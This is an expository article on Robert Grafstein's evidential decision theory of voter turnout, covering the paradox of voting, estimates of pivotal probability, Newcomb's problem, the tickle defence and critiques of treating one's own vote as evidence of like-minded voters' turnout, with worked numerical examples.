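# Robert Grafstein's evidential decision theory of voter turnout

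## The turnout puzzle and two theories of rational choice

The political scientist Robert Grafstein published his evidential decision theory of voter turnout in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 1991. Turnout is the share of eligible citizens who vote. Millions of people vote in national elections, although voting takes time and effort and a single ballot almost never decides who wins. Grafstein proposed that a citizen's decision to vote is evidence that like-minded citizens will vote too, and that this evidence can be a reason to vote. His proposal draws on attempts by economists and political scientists to explain why anyone votes, and on a dispute among philosophers about how to choose when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

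### The condition for voting

Anthony Downs, in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), treated the voter as someone who weighs costs against benefits. In the form that later writers adopted, a citizen votes only if

pB > C

Here p is the pivotal probability, the chance that this one vote changes who wins. B is the benefit to the voter if the preferred side wins. C is the cost of voting, including the trip to the polling station and whatever else the voter could have done with the time. Dowding (2005) points out in *Is it Rational to Vote?* that this inequality comes more from writers of the 1960s than from Downs, who worried mainly that voters would have no incentive to inform themselves.

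Suppose a victory is worth $10,000 to a citizen and p is 1 in 10 million. Then pB is a tenth of a cent, and almost any inconvenience outweighs it. If voting costs the citizen $10, the victory would have to be worth $100 million. Dowding cites work from the 1970s suggesting that in a large electorate a voter may well be more likely to die on the way to the polls than to decide the result. Yet people vote, and political scientists call this mismatch between the condition and actual behaviour the paradox of voting (or, just as often, of not voting).

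### How small is p?

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, calculated p for the 2008 US presidential election from state forecasts a week before polling day. Americans elect a president state by state, so the calculation multiplies two probabilities: that the voter's state is necessary for a win in the electoral college, and that the state's vote is tied if so. The answer was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the four states where a vote was likeliest to matter. For the average American voter it was 1 in 60 million. (Strictly, if a coin toss settles ties, a vote that breaks a tie changes the winner only half the time. At these magnitudes a factor of two hardly matters.)

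Other published figures differ from these by dozens of orders of magnitude. Dowding reports an estimate of 0.00006 for a presidential election in which every voter is exactly as likely to choose one candidate as the other, and another of 10⁻⁹⁰ when that probability is 0.499 instead of 0.5. Both come from a model that treats each vote as an independent toss of the same coin. With n other voters, each choosing the first candidate with probability q, the chance of a tie is approximately

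√(2/πn) × [4q(1 − q)]^(n/2)

If q is exactly 0.5, the bracket equals 1 and only the square root remains, which is about 1 in 12,500 for 100 million voters. If q is 0.499, the bracket is 0.999996, but the formula raises it to the fifty-millionth power, which gives roughly 10⁻⁸⁷ before the square root shrinks it further. At 50.5 per cent support and 122 million voters, the size of the 2004 electorate, the chance drops below 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹, a figure that Zach Barnett examines in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020).

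These tiny numbers mostly reflect a bad assumption. The coin-toss model leaves almost no room for the forecast to be wrong, but nobody knows before an election that support is exactly 50.5 per cent. In *Casting the Decisive Vote*, Ord (2023) describes the model's distribution of vote shares as a peak so narrow that a slight shift away from the centre leaves practically nothing at 50 per cent. He replaces it with a much weaker assumption, that the probabilities of the possible vote shares have a single peak. On at least one side of 50 per cent, the probabilities then never fall as the vote share approaches 50 per cent. That side contains about n/2 possible results, and their total probability is at least u, the underdog's chance of winning. A tie must be at least as likely as the average result on that side, so its probability is at least 2u/n. This lower bound is 1/n in an even race, 1/(5n)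 if the underdog has a 10 per cent chance, and 1/(50n) if the underdog has a 1 per cent chance.

So p falls as a race becomes lopsided, but much more slowly than the coin-toss figures suggest. It can still become very small in a safe state. Andrew Gelman, discussing Ord's argument in the blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), noted that 15 to 20 million Californians could be expected to vote for president and that the chance of a tie there was far below 1 in 20 million. Ord adds that even if California were tied, the rest of the country would probably have voted so heavily Republican that California's electoral votes would not change the result.

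The dispute over p matters a great deal to a voter who counts benefits to the whole population, since that total grows with the size of the electorate, but it matters little to one who counts only personal benefits. Even Barnett, who defends voting as a way of changing the outcome, concedes that voting would hardly ever be rational for a wholly self-interested person.

The inequality explains changes in turnout better than it explains the level of turnout. Dowding cites a survey by André Blais in which 28 of 33 studies found that more people vote in closer elections. But the effect is small, and some of it may be due to parties campaigning harder in close races.

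### The duty term

William Riker and Peter Ordeshook offered the best-known repair. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, wanted to keep the calculus of rational choice without the conclusion that voting is irrational. They added a term D for the satisfaction of voting whatever the result, such as the sense of having done one's duty or of having stood up for a candidate. The condition becomes

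pB + D > C

Since pB is close to zero, this is nearly the same as D > C, which means that people vote when the satisfaction they get from voting exceeds its cost.

Geys (2006), in *'Rational' Theories of Voter Turnout*, describes two problems with this repair. It makes turnout depend on something almost unconnected with choosing a government. Worse, it lets a theorist explain any act by supposing, after the fact, that people enjoy it, and a theory that allows this predicts nothing. Ordeshook (2006), looking back on the 1968 paper, thought the complaint one-sided, since nobody accuses an economist of tautology for saying that people enter restaurants because they are hungry. He saw no more reason to be suspicious of a private satisfaction in the case of voting.

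The comparison is fair up to a point. An observer can establish that someone is hungry without seeing whether they go into a restaurant, and the duty term likewise needs evidence that is independent of whether people vote. Dowding cites some, from research in which rain reduced turnout only among people with a weak sense of civic duty, as one would expect if duty outweighs small inconveniences for everyone else. But duty alone does not explain why the same citizens vote in one election and skip the next. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983), in *A strategic calculus of voting*, observe that more Americans vote in presidential years than in off years, and more in contested elections than in uncontested ones. People may feel a stronger duty to vote in bigger elections, but that is very hard to test.

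### Why game theory did not settle the matter

Palfrey and Rosenthal had a more basic objection to the original puzzle. The usual argument rests on the assumption that everybody else votes, which makes p tiny, so a rational citizen stays at home. But if every citizen reasoned that way, nobody would vote, and a single ballot would then decide the election, so p would be 1. If they all noticed this and voted, p would be tiny again. Turnout and p depend on each other, so one cannot fix p first and then work out turnout. They called the standard conclusion a logical fallacy, not a true paradox.

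Their model divides the electorate into two teams with opposed preferences. Every citizen faces the same cost of voting, gains 1 if their own team wins and gains nothing if it loses. Very small cases show the two pressures. Suppose a coin toss settles ties and the cost of voting is below one half. With one citizen on each side, both vote, although both would be better off if they both stayed at home and left the result to the coin. With two citizens on the same side and no opposition, each would rather the other voted. In one stable outcome, one votes and the other free-rides. In another, each votes with probability 1 − 2c, where c is the cost.

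For large electorates they found only two types of equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no citizen would gain by changing course alone. In one type almost nobody votes. In the other, turnout approaches twice the minority's share of the electorate, so a minority of 40 per cent goes with a turnout of about 80 per cent. For example, the whole minority might vote while just enough of the majority turns out to match it. The totals are then nearly equal, so a tie is a realistic possibility and voting can be worth the effort even for citizens with no sense of duty.

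This result depends on citizens knowing how many people are on each side and what voting costs them. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1985), in *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty*, dropped that assumption. Once voters are unsure of one another's preferences and costs, the high-turnout equilibria disappear, and in a large electorate only people with a negligible or negative net cost vote. A negative net cost means that D is greater than C, which brings back the duty term that the earlier model did not need.

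### Two ways to weigh an act

In a passage that Dowding quotes, Downs wrote that the likely winner will win however a given citizen votes, "as long as the other citizens vote independently of him." Two people's votes can fail to be independent in two ways. One vote might influence the other, as when someone sees a neighbour leave for the polls and follows. Or one vote might only be a sign of the other, because the same things influence both people. Two theories of rational choice differ on whether the second kind of connection should count in a decision.

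Both theories begin with a list of states, the ways the world might be that the agent's act cannot influence, exactly one of which is actual. Write Pr(S) for the probability of a state S, Pr(S | A) for its probability given that the agent does act A, and V(S & A) for the value of doing A in that state. Gallow, in a review of *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, gives the formulas, each of which adds up a product over all the states:

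- Causal decision theory: choose the act with the highest sum of Pr(S) × V(S & A).
- Evidential decision theory: choose the act with the highest sum of Pr(S | A) × V(S & A).

The second sum is the act's conditional expected utility. An agent who maximises the first sum chooses the act expected to bring about the best results, while one who maximises the second chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. For most decisions the two sums agree. Taking an umbrella, for example, is no evidence about the weather for its owner, so the probability of rain is the same whether or not it is conditioned on taking the umbrella. The sums can differ only when an act is evidence about a state that it does nothing to produce.

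### Newcomb's problem

The standard case of this kind comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and Robert Nozick brought it to philosophers' attention in 1969. A player may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both. The player knows all this, and knows that the predictor is usually right.

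Let m be the probability that the million is there. Under the causal formula, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × m, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Nothing the player does now can change m, so taking both is better whatever m is.

On the evidential formula the probability of the million depends on the choice. Let r be the predictor's accuracy, the same for either choice. Then:

- One box is worth $1,000,000 × r.
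- Both boxes are worth $1,000 × r + $1,001,000 × (1 − r).

Taking one box has the higher conditional expected utility when 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, that is, when the predictor's accuracy, r, is greater than 0.5005. At 60 per cent accuracy, for example, taking one box has a conditional expected utility of $600,000 and taking both has $401,000. The threshold is close to 0.5 because the sure $1,000 is small relative to the million. If the transparent box held $500,000, the threshold would be 0.75.

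Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box tend to leave richer. Causal theorists answer that for those who take both, the opaque box was already empty before they chose, so they made the best of worse opportunities.

### From a predictor to another person

In his 1979 article "Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb Problem", David Lewis argued that the structure of Newcomb's problem appears, even without a predictor, whenever two sufficiently similar people face a prisoner's dilemma. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* presents the argument with Newcomb's sums of money in place of prison sentences. Two prisoners, call them Ann and Ben, must each decide in isolation whether to inform on the other. Ann's payoffs are as follows, and Ben's mirror them.

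| | Ben stays silent | Ben informs |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays silent | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Ann informs | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever Ben does, Ann gets $1,000 more by informing. She cannot affect his choice, so according to causal decision theory she should inform. So should Ben, and they end up with $1,000 each. But suppose Ann knows that she and Ben approach such puzzles in much the same way. Her silence is then evidence of his. If c is the probability that they choose alike, her expected payoff is $1,000,000 × c if she stays silent and $1,000 × c + $1,001,000 × (1 − c) if she informs. These are the two sums from Newcomb's problem with c in place of r, so silence has the higher expected payoff when c is above the same threshold, 0.5005. Ben's silence corresponds to the million in the opaque box, and the extra $1,000 for informing corresponds to the transparent one. Lewis was a causal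 theorist, and one can accept that the two problems share a structure without accepting the evidential answer to either.

The argument does establish that a Newcomb problem requires only another person whose choice matches one's own slightly more often than chance, and a prize that is large compared with the cost of cooperating. No predictor with uncanny powers is needed. Elections seem to offer both conditions. The other citizens on Ann's side take Ben's place, the cost of voting corresponds to the $1,000 she gives up by staying silent, and victory corresponds to the million. Gallow mentions voting as an everyday example, in which people who find themselves going to the polls have evidence that others like them are going too, and so that their candidate will win, even though their own ballots are extremely unlikely to decide the result. The match with Lewis's case is not exact, because Ann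 had one partner and no opponents, whereas a voter has millions of both, and whatever brings out one side may bring out the other.

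## Grafstein's argument that one's vote is evidence of other votes

To handle millions of partners and millions of opponents, Grafstein divides the electorate into two political groups. A citizen may know little about how the electorate as a whole will behave, but does know that the members of their own group have a lot in common with them. Dowding and Wikisum's *Grafstein*, an anonymous student summary of the 1991 article, between them describe an argument with these steps:

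1. Members of a political group are alike. They want the same side to win, and similar influences act on them when they decide whether to vote.
2. Their turnout decisions are therefore statistically dependent: a member is more likely to vote when other members vote.
3. So a citizen's own vote raises the probability that the group turns out.
4. The group, unlike the citizen, is large enough to affect the result.
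5. A rational citizen maximises conditional expected utility.
6. So voting can be rational for a citizen whose own ballot will almost certainly make no difference.

One citizen's vote can raise the probability that others in the group will vote without influencing them. A member who votes by post and tells nobody has the same evidence as one who votes publicly. If members vote more often in years when something has mobilised the group, then learning that one member has voted makes it more likely that this is such a year, and therefore that other members will vote too. This is ordinary probability theory, and pollsters rely on it whenever they use a sample to estimate something about a population. Grafstein's theory is distinctive because it counts the citizen's own vote as part of the sample while the citizen is still deciding whether to cast it.

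An obvious worry is that a citizen might vote out of character, in which case the vote would say nothing about the others. Grafstein's reply, which Wikisum quotes from the article, is that people can act out of character over time and so break the statistical link, but that a rational agent cannot expect to do so, since "a change of type is not something an agent simply wills into existence." On this view a citizen's decision shows what type of person the citizen is, and other people of that type are deciding too. (The anonymous summariser wondered whether the remark undermines the argument that it defends.)

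### The colleague on the way to work

Grafstein illustrates the idea with an example. Suppose you want to catch a colleague before they reach the office, and you know they can take only two routes. Your tastes and theirs are nearly identical, so it makes sense to ask yourself which route you would take from their home and wait there. Your answer is evidence about which route your colleague will take, even though they don't know you asked the question and your answer doesn't affect their choice.

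In the election, the other members of the group take the colleague's place. The citizen cannot observe or influence them, but is very like them and so can infer what they are likely to do from his or her own decision. Critics have focused on the fact that the person reasons from a preference between routes in the first case but from a decision to vote in the second.

### What takes the place of the pivotal probability

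The last step before the conclusion is the one that changes the arithmetic. With B and C as before, the conditional expected utilities are:

- Voting: Pr(win | vote) × B − C
- Abstaining: Pr(win | abstain) × B

Voting has the higher value when

[Pr(win | vote) − Pr(win | abstain)] × B > C

The difference in square brackets is the evidential gain. The condition has the same form as pB > C, with the evidential gain in place of the pivotal probability p. The two conditions coincide if everybody else votes independently of the citizen. The citizen's vote can then be associated with victory only by producing it, so the evidential gain equals p. Downs stipulated this independence, but Grafstein denies that it holds within a group.

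The condition contains no duty term and does not require concern for other people, since B can be a purely personal benefit. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a paper on Newcomb's problem, also assumes selfish voters in its discussion of elections, because voting is a more interesting test of decision theory if concern for others cannot settle the choice.

Dowding groups Grafstein's proposal with other attempts to repair the p in the formula. Grafstein keeps the probabilities but changes which ones count. In 1974, John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina had suggested that voters ignore probabilities and minimise their greatest possible regret, which would come from staying at home and seeing their side lose by one vote. Dowding objects to their proposal because elections are not that uncertain, and because a rule without probabilities cannot explain why close elections draw more voters.

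### An illustration

The numbers below are my illustration, not Grafstein's. Let B = 1000, C = 1 and p = 1 in 10 million. The voter's group is in one of two conditions, which the voter thinks are equally likely before deciding.

| | Mobilised | Not mobilised |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the group that votes | 60% | 50% |
| Probability that its side wins | 0.7 | 0.3 |

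The voter regards themselves as a typical member, so their own chance of voting is 60 per cent with mobilisation and 50 per cent without it. In 200 such elections, 100 of each kind, the voter would on average vote in 60 of the mobilised elections and 50 of the others, or 110 in all. The probability of mobilisation given that they vote is therefore 60/110, or 0.545. They would abstain in 40 of the mobilised elections and 50 of the others, so the probability of mobilisation given that they abstain is 40/90, or 0.444.

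The chance of victory then follows:

- Given voting: 0.545 × 0.7 + 0.455 × 0.3 = 0.518
- Given abstaining: 0.444 × 0.7 + 0.556 × 0.3 = 0.478

The evidential gain is about 0.04, forty times the 0.001 needed to justify the cost of voting (0.001 × 1000 = 1). The causal calculation gives pB = 0.0001, one ten-thousandth of the cost, so a causal theorist can accept every figure in the table and still abstain.

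The size of the electorate does not affect the calculation, provided the probabilities in the table stay the same, whereas p shrinks as the electorate grows. The gap between 0.7 and 0.3 could also be far smaller. With the same turnout figures, a gap of one percentage point in the chance of victory would just about cover the cost of voting. It is more realistic to shrink the turnout gap too, since a small rise in turnout should have a small effect on the result. If both gaps shrink in proportion, the voter breaks even when mobilisation adds about 1.6 percentage points to the group's turnout and raises its chance of winning from roughly 47 to 53 per cent.

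The evidential condition, unlike minimax regret, gives citizens more reason to vote in a close election than in a lopsided one. If mobilisation only raises the chance of victory from 0.998 to 0.999, for example, the evidential gain is about 0.0001 and the voter should stay at home.

The figures 0.7 and 0.3 already allow for what the opposing group does when the voter's own group is mobilised. If the events that mobilise the voter's group bring out both groups equally, the two figures may be equal, and the evidential gain then falls to zero, or strictly to p. If those events bring out more opponents than supporters, the voter's own turnout is evidence against their side winning.

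### The formal model

According to Dowding, Grafstein kept the framework of the game-theoretic models of turnout but replaced the causal decision theory that citizens in them follow with the evidential theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

The high-turnout equilibria in Palfrey and Rosenthal's model disappeared when they revised it in 1985. Dowding says other game-theoretic models also tend to predict much lower turnout than real elections show. In one of them, turnout drops to zero as the parties converge on the median voter's position. He suspects that with so many players, strategy matters little and each citizen might as well be playing against nature.

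Two very small elections show what the replacement does. They are again illustrations and not Grafstein's. Take two citizens on the same side, with no opponents and a coin toss if nobody votes. Victory is worth 1 to each of them and voting costs 0.3. A citizen who takes the other's vote as given does better to stay at home and enjoy a free victory. Now suppose that each thinks there is a 0.9 chance that they will both do the same thing:

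- Voting guarantees victory and is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
- Abstaining is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, because the other will probably abstain too and leave the result to the coin.

Both therefore vote. Free-riding is still possible, but each citizen has to regard it as unlikely to work.

If the same two people are on opposite sides, the advice reverses. Voting is now worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.25, since it probably leads to a tie in which both bear the cost of voting. Abstaining is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so both stay at home, whereas in Palfrey and Rosenthal's version of this election both vote. Because similarity between allies encourages turnout but similarity between opponents discourages it, an evidential theory of turnout needs the dependence within each group to be stronger than the dependence between them.

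A further difficulty in a large election is that the table above assumes turnout of 60 and 50 per cent, whereas a theory of turnout has to derive such figures. With an evidential gain of 0.04 and a benefit of 1000, every member whose cost is below about 40 should vote. If voting cost everyone 1, the whole group would turn out at every election. Mobilisation would then make no difference to turnout, a vote would be no evidence of mobilisation, and the evidential gain would vanish. Turnout and the evidential gain depend on each other, much as turnout and p do in the older models, so they can only be determined together, in equilibrium.

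Grafstein devoted most of the article to a formal model of this kind. According to Wikisum, he proved that his premises lead to equilibria consistent with the turnout political scientists observe. That would be a considerable advantage over the earlier models. But the summary is weak evidence of how well the model fits real elections, because it gives no turnout figures and Adam R. Brown, who keeps it online, does not vouch for its accuracy.

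### Later statements of the view

Grafstein returned to the argument in a chapter of a 1992 book. Grafstein (1999), in *Choice-free rationality*, then applied conditional expected utility to political behaviour generally, with chapters on group identity, ideology and self-interest, though voting remained the standard example. The book's jacket describes a voter who compares the likelihood of victory given her own participation with its likelihood given her abstention, as in the worked example. The jacket's general definition is less precise. It makes expected utility conditional on "the probability that her act will bring the event about", which, taken literally, would bring back the pivotal probability that Grafstein wanted to do without.

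By this time he was also defending the theory as an account of rationality. This needs a separate defence because a critic could accept that people behave as conditional expected utility predicts but call that behaviour irrational. Dowding cites Grafstein's work of 1999 as an extended reply to that charge. In *What Rational Political Actors Can Expect*, Grafstein (2002) compared the standard definition of rationality with one on which rational people maximise their expected utility given their acts. He argued that the second explains political phenomena that the first has difficulty explaining, and that people who follow it are rational in the normative sense, meaning that they choose as they ought to. He also argued that some well-known work in political science had implicitly relied on its assumptions, and he showed formally how it can support equilibria in two-person games.

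Grafstein wrote the chapter "Newcomb's Problem is Everyone's Problem" for Ahmed's *Newcomb's Problem*, a 2018 collection of philosophical essays. Its subtitle refers to political and economic decisions "when behavior is interdependent". In *Philosophical Thought Experiment Sheds Light on Why Some Choose to Vote*, an announcement of the chapter by his own university, the University of Georgia, Grafstein said that the problem "isn't an esoteric issue" and called voting the most notable of the many decisions it applies to. Spencer, in a review of the collection, took him to believe that the world is full of Newcomb problems and that social scientists cannot do without them. José Luis Bermúdez argues in the collection's opening chapter that an ideal agent can never face a Newcomb problem.

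## Whether a decision to vote is evidence, and whether that is a reason

### Going for a walk

Dowding accepts that, in the colleague example, what we know about a colleague can help us guess his route. But he says we cannot get a colleague to go for a walk, or make it more probable that he will, by going for one ourselves. He thinks the decision to go for a walk is the correct analogy, because a voter is deciding whether to vote at all and hopes that others will vote too.

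Dowding makes two claims, one about causation and one about probability. Grafstein accepts that one person's walk does not cause another's, since the voter in his theory influences nobody. The claim about probability is false if it concerns conditional probability. Suppose two friends live in the same town and both like to walk in good weather. A relative abroad who hears that one of them went for a walk on Sunday should think it more likely that the other did too, because the weather there was probably good.

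Unlike the relative, the walker already knew about the weather, because she looked out of the window before she left, so she learns nothing more about her friend from her own departure. Dowding's objection is much stronger as a point about her evidence than as a point about probability in general. A pollster can obviously learn something from a vote, but it is less obvious that the voter can, given how much voters already know about why they are voting.

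Dowding adds in a note that someone who tried to produce walks in this way would become less like the colleague, unless the colleague reasoned in the same strange way. Wikisum makes much the same objection: people who honestly want to abstain have no reason to expect that others like them will vote if they force themselves to. Grafstein's remark that nobody simply wills a change of type partly answers this. If rational people act according to type, a rational decision to vote does show the voter's type, but the voter learns something from it only if they did not already know their type. People who already know it learn nothing about the group by voting, whether they are abstainers dragging themselves to the polls or voters going as usual. So the remark answers the objection for voters who find out their type by deciding, but leaves it more or less intact for everyone else.

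### The tickle defence

Philosophers have debated this point mostly through an imaginary case in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. Almost everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking and believes this should smoke. Yet smoking seems to be evidence of having the gene, so evidential decision theory seems to advise against it.

The usual reply is the tickle defence, developed by the philosopher Ellery Eells. The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke. Someone who feels this urge, or tickle, already has evidence of the gene, and lighting the cigarette adds none, so evidential decision theory permits smoking. Eells meant this as a defence of evidential decision theory, as Gallow notes. It is awkward for an evidential theory of turnout because voters also have urges, so the act of voting may give them no new evidence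 either.

In the worked example, suppose mobilisation makes members keen to vote, so that 40 per cent are keen in a mobilised year and 20 per cent in any other. Keen members vote with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.4, whatever the year. Turnout is then 60 per cent with mobilisation and 50 per cent without it, as before. A member who notices that they are keen should raise their estimate of the probability of mobilisation from 1/2 to 2/3, and of the chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.567. A member who notices no keenness should lower their estimate of the chance of victory to 0.471. Both of these large changes happen before the member decides whether to vote. For the keen member, the chance of victory is 0.567 whether they vote or abstain, apart from p.

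Bermúdez generalises the argument. On Gallow's account, a person in a realistic case can gather the readily available information before choosing. The choice then gives them no further evidence about the state, so Pr(S | A) equals Pr(S) for every state and the two decision theories agree. Bermúdez gives his reason for crediting people with so much self-knowledge in a footnote, which *against newcomb* (2025), a blog post defending his conclusion, quotes at length. A Newcomb problem is supposed to be a dilemma for the person in it, not just a pattern that an observer might notice. That person must be able to reason their way to both conflicting recommendations, which requires knowing their own probabilities and utilities.

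In the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* (2021), Wolfgang Schwarz is unconvinced by a similar claim in Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. People who don't know their own utilities may be unable to calculate which act has the highest expected utility, but decision theory only requires that they choose it. Schwarz also doubts that deliberation removes the news an act carries. Someone who has become certain that they will smoke learns nothing more from smoking, but by then they have already decided. Before that, the act can still carry news. This seems right for voters, who often don't know how much they care about an election until the day arrives, and Grafstein's theory doesn't require them to calculate anything.

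Ahmed accepts the tickle defence for smoking but not for a prisoner's dilemma, in a passage that the statistician Radford Neal quotes in *When to take one box, when to take two*. Ahmed imagines that the two prisoners share a way of deliberating that involves some chance. A prisoner may know what she wanted at the start and which way she was leaning halfway through, but she can find out where the process ends only by deciding. Until then, either decision is evidence of what her partner will decide.

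In the example, this would mean that mobilisation affects whether keen members vote as well as how many members are keen. If keen members vote 90 per cent of the time in a mobilised year and 89 per cent of the time in other years, turnout hardly changes, but a keen member's vote has an evidential gain of about 0.01. That is ten times the gain needed to cover the cost of voting. With these figures, the tickle defence removes the evidential reason to vote only if it holds almost exactly.

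Elections may not contain such an effect. Chance alone will not produce it, because if each keen member tosses a private coin with known odds, one toss is no evidence about the others. The factors they share have to be partly unknown to them, as Neal says of the prisoners. He also finds it odd that Ahmed relies on shared deliberation here, since Ahmed had called it absurd that a gene could make people smoke by changing their decision rule. Ahmed's reason was that the gene would also lead people who had never heard of the correlation to smoke. Neal thinks a gene could work through the decision rule, though he admits his story is implausible. Ahmed's objection could also be raised about elections. A popular candidate brings out many people who have never wondered whether their vote is evidence, presumably by making them care more about the result, and a reflective voter can usually notice that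 they care more.

Bermúdez does not claim to have settled the voting case. In another footnote that *against newcomb* quotes, he says that people who treat their votes as signs of other votes cannot also treat other voters as independent, so he thinks the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. He allows that it might still be a real Newcomb problem. His main doubt is whether abstaining is the better act whatever the others do, once the payoffs include loyalties and obligations. This is a fair doubt about actual elections, but it doesn't apply to a voter who has no such motives.

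### Polls, opponents and safe states

A voter can also learn about the group without introspection. If the voter in the worked example already knows that the group is mobilised, the chance of victory is 0.7 whether or not they vote, and the evidential gain falls from 0.04 to p. If the voter is only 95 per cent confident of this, the gain is still about 0.008. They have to be about 99.4 per cent sure before it drops below 0.001, the minimum that justifies the cost of voting. If mobilisation made less difference to turnout or to the result, the gain would drop below that minimum at a much lower level of confidence.

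Neal's treatment of the prisoner's dilemma suggests another way to measure how much knowledge of other people is too much for the evidential argument to work. He calculates that, with Newcomb's sums of money, cooperation has the higher conditional expected utility for a prisoner whose knowledge of people like herself is equivalent to having watched fewer than 1,000 of them choose, half cooperating and half defecting. By the same method, if a voter's knowledge is equivalent to having watched n comparable citizens decide, voting instead of abstaining raises the turnout they should expect by 1/(n + 1). In the worked example, each extra point of turnout corresponds to four points in the chance of victory, so voting and abstaining have equal conditional expected utility when n is about 4,000. Large polls reach that many people, but they record intentions, not actions.

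In *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, Sam Fullhart gives three replies to the problem of polls. Polls leave the result uncertain in the states that matter, they may strengthen the evidence a vote provides by showing a voter that others are weighing the same considerations, and many voters haven't seen them. The third reply is sound, but it gives the least informed citizens the best reason to vote. The second holds only while it is uncertain what those considerations will lead people to do. If the polls have settled that too, a voter's own decision provides no further evidence about what others will do.

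The evidential gain also falls to p if whatever mobilises the voter's group mobilises the opponents equally. Fullhart accepts that this can happen, since a plan for redistributive taxes might bring out both supporters and opponents, but thinks an exact match unlikely. However, an inexact match does not help if it favours the opponents. Fullhart acknowledges that this is hard to judge because, as people sort themselves into partisan communities, their choices become more closely linked to those of both their allies and their opponents.

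The evidential case for voting differs most from the causal one in safe states. Fullhart gives the example of a New Jersey voter in 2020, when *The Economist* forecast that Joe Biden would win 56 to 64 per cent of the state's vote and put his chance of carrying it well above 99 per cent. An extra ballot there has almost no chance of changing who becomes president, but it may be evidence of what similar people in swing states are doing. If it is, the voter has much the same evidential reason to vote as someone who lives in a swing state. This holds only if the common influence on their decisions crosses state lines. Heavy rain in Newark or an energetic local party would link the voter only to people whose votes are equally unlikely to matter.

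Fullhart supports the link between voters with demographic patterns, such as that rural white men without degrees are more likely to vote Republican. Such patterns mostly concern party preference, which a voter already knows when deciding whether to turn out. Grafstein's argument works only if people who share a party turn out in greater numbers in the same years, for reasons the voter has not yet identified. That is plausible, but the evidential gain for a well-informed and self-aware voter is probably far smaller than the 0.04 in the worked example.

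### From evidence to a reason

Ahmed thinks that if some evidential gain survives all this and is large enough to outweigh the burden of voting, a vote can be worth casting for the news it brings. In a few pages of his 2014 book, he argues that voting in a large election is a many-player prisoner's dilemma. He suggests that people may vote because they take their own decision as a sign that others who share their politics will vote too. According to Schwarz, prisoner's dilemmas are the only realistic Newcomb problems that Ahmed recognises, and in these neither the evidential answer nor the causal one is obviously wrong.

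Neal argues that the causal answer is right, and that a simpler game makes this easier to see. In his impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor estimates what share of a whole population would take only the opaque box, rather than examining each player. It puts $1,000,000 in everyone's opaque box if that share is above one half, and nothing in anyone's if it is below. Players know that the share is, say, either 80 or 20 per cent, but not which.

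A player who thinks the two possible shares equally likely, and who considers themselves typical, should conclude from taking one box that the share is 80 per cent with probability 0.8. Taking one box then has a conditional expected utility of $800,000, and taking both has $201,000. The evidential advice is the same as in the original problem, but the familiar taunt that people who take one box end up richer no longer works, because either everyone finds the million or no one does. People who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, whether they are in the fortunate population ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000) or the unfortunate one ($1,000 against nothing).

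Neal applies this to voting with a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible citizens vote yes, so opponents can stay at home. A supporter doesn't know what share will vote yes, but their own decision to vote should raise their estimate of it, just as taking one box does in the game. The chance that their ballot changes the result is negligible. The supporter should therefore vote under evidential decision theory but stay at home under causal decision theory. Neal agrees with the causal conclusion, though only for a purely selfish voter.

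Neal's argument for this begins with a case in which everyone wants to smoke equally and the gene inclines people towards one decision rule or another. The tickle defence fails here because the desire to smoke no longer reveals, before the decision, who has the gene. Neal thinks that one should still smoke, because the link between smoking and cancer comes only from ignorance about a common cause that the smoker cannot change. The impersonal game and the referendum have the same structure, with more obscure common causes. If the voter knew exactly what those causes were, the link would vanish and only the cost of voting would remain. Neal argues that since this is true whatever the causes are, not knowing them should make no difference.

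In the worked example, a voter who learns that the group is mobilised should abstain, since pB is far below C, and so should a voter who learns that it is not. The evidential theorist votes only while the matter is unknown, even though either answer would remove the reason for voting. According to Neal, Ahmed replies to arguments of this kind that getting the information changes the problem a person faces. The act is a sign of the state of the world only before the person has the information, so the right choice can change afterwards. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already think that a sign can be a reason.

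Appeals to results also lead to disagreement about which results to compare. In 200 elections like those of the example, the voter's side wins 57 of the 110 in which the voter turns out (52 per cent) and 43 of the other 90 (48 per cent). But it wins 70 per cent of the mobilised elections and 30 per cent of the others, whether or not the voter turns out. A causal theorist will say that only the comparisons within each kind of election are fair, because they hold the voter's opportunities fixed. In a chapter of the 2018 collection, Ahmed agrees that opportunities should be equal but defines them by what the agent's current intention is evidence about. By that standard, a voter who does not know which kind of election this is has the same opportunities in both, so the overall record counts. Jack Spencer, reviewing the collection, objects that one could then improve people's opportunities merely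 by deluding them. He also cites a survey, published in 2014, in which about 60 per cent of the philosophers who took a side on Newcomb's problem chose both boxes, so there is no consensus for either view.

Neal gives one more case, in which a person's vote is evidence that the opposing candidate will gain more votes. Tolerant people tend to be liberal, and conscientious people tend to be conservative. A voter who is both tolerant and conscientious supports the liberal candidate. Conscientious people have their own way of deciding whether to vote, so this voter's turnout is evidence only about the turnout of other conscientious people. If there are 10 million conscientious people and 70 per cent are conservative, each extra percentage point of turnout among them brings 70,000 votes for the conservative and 30,000 for the liberal. Under evidential decision theory, this liberal should stay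 at home, even if voting is no burden.

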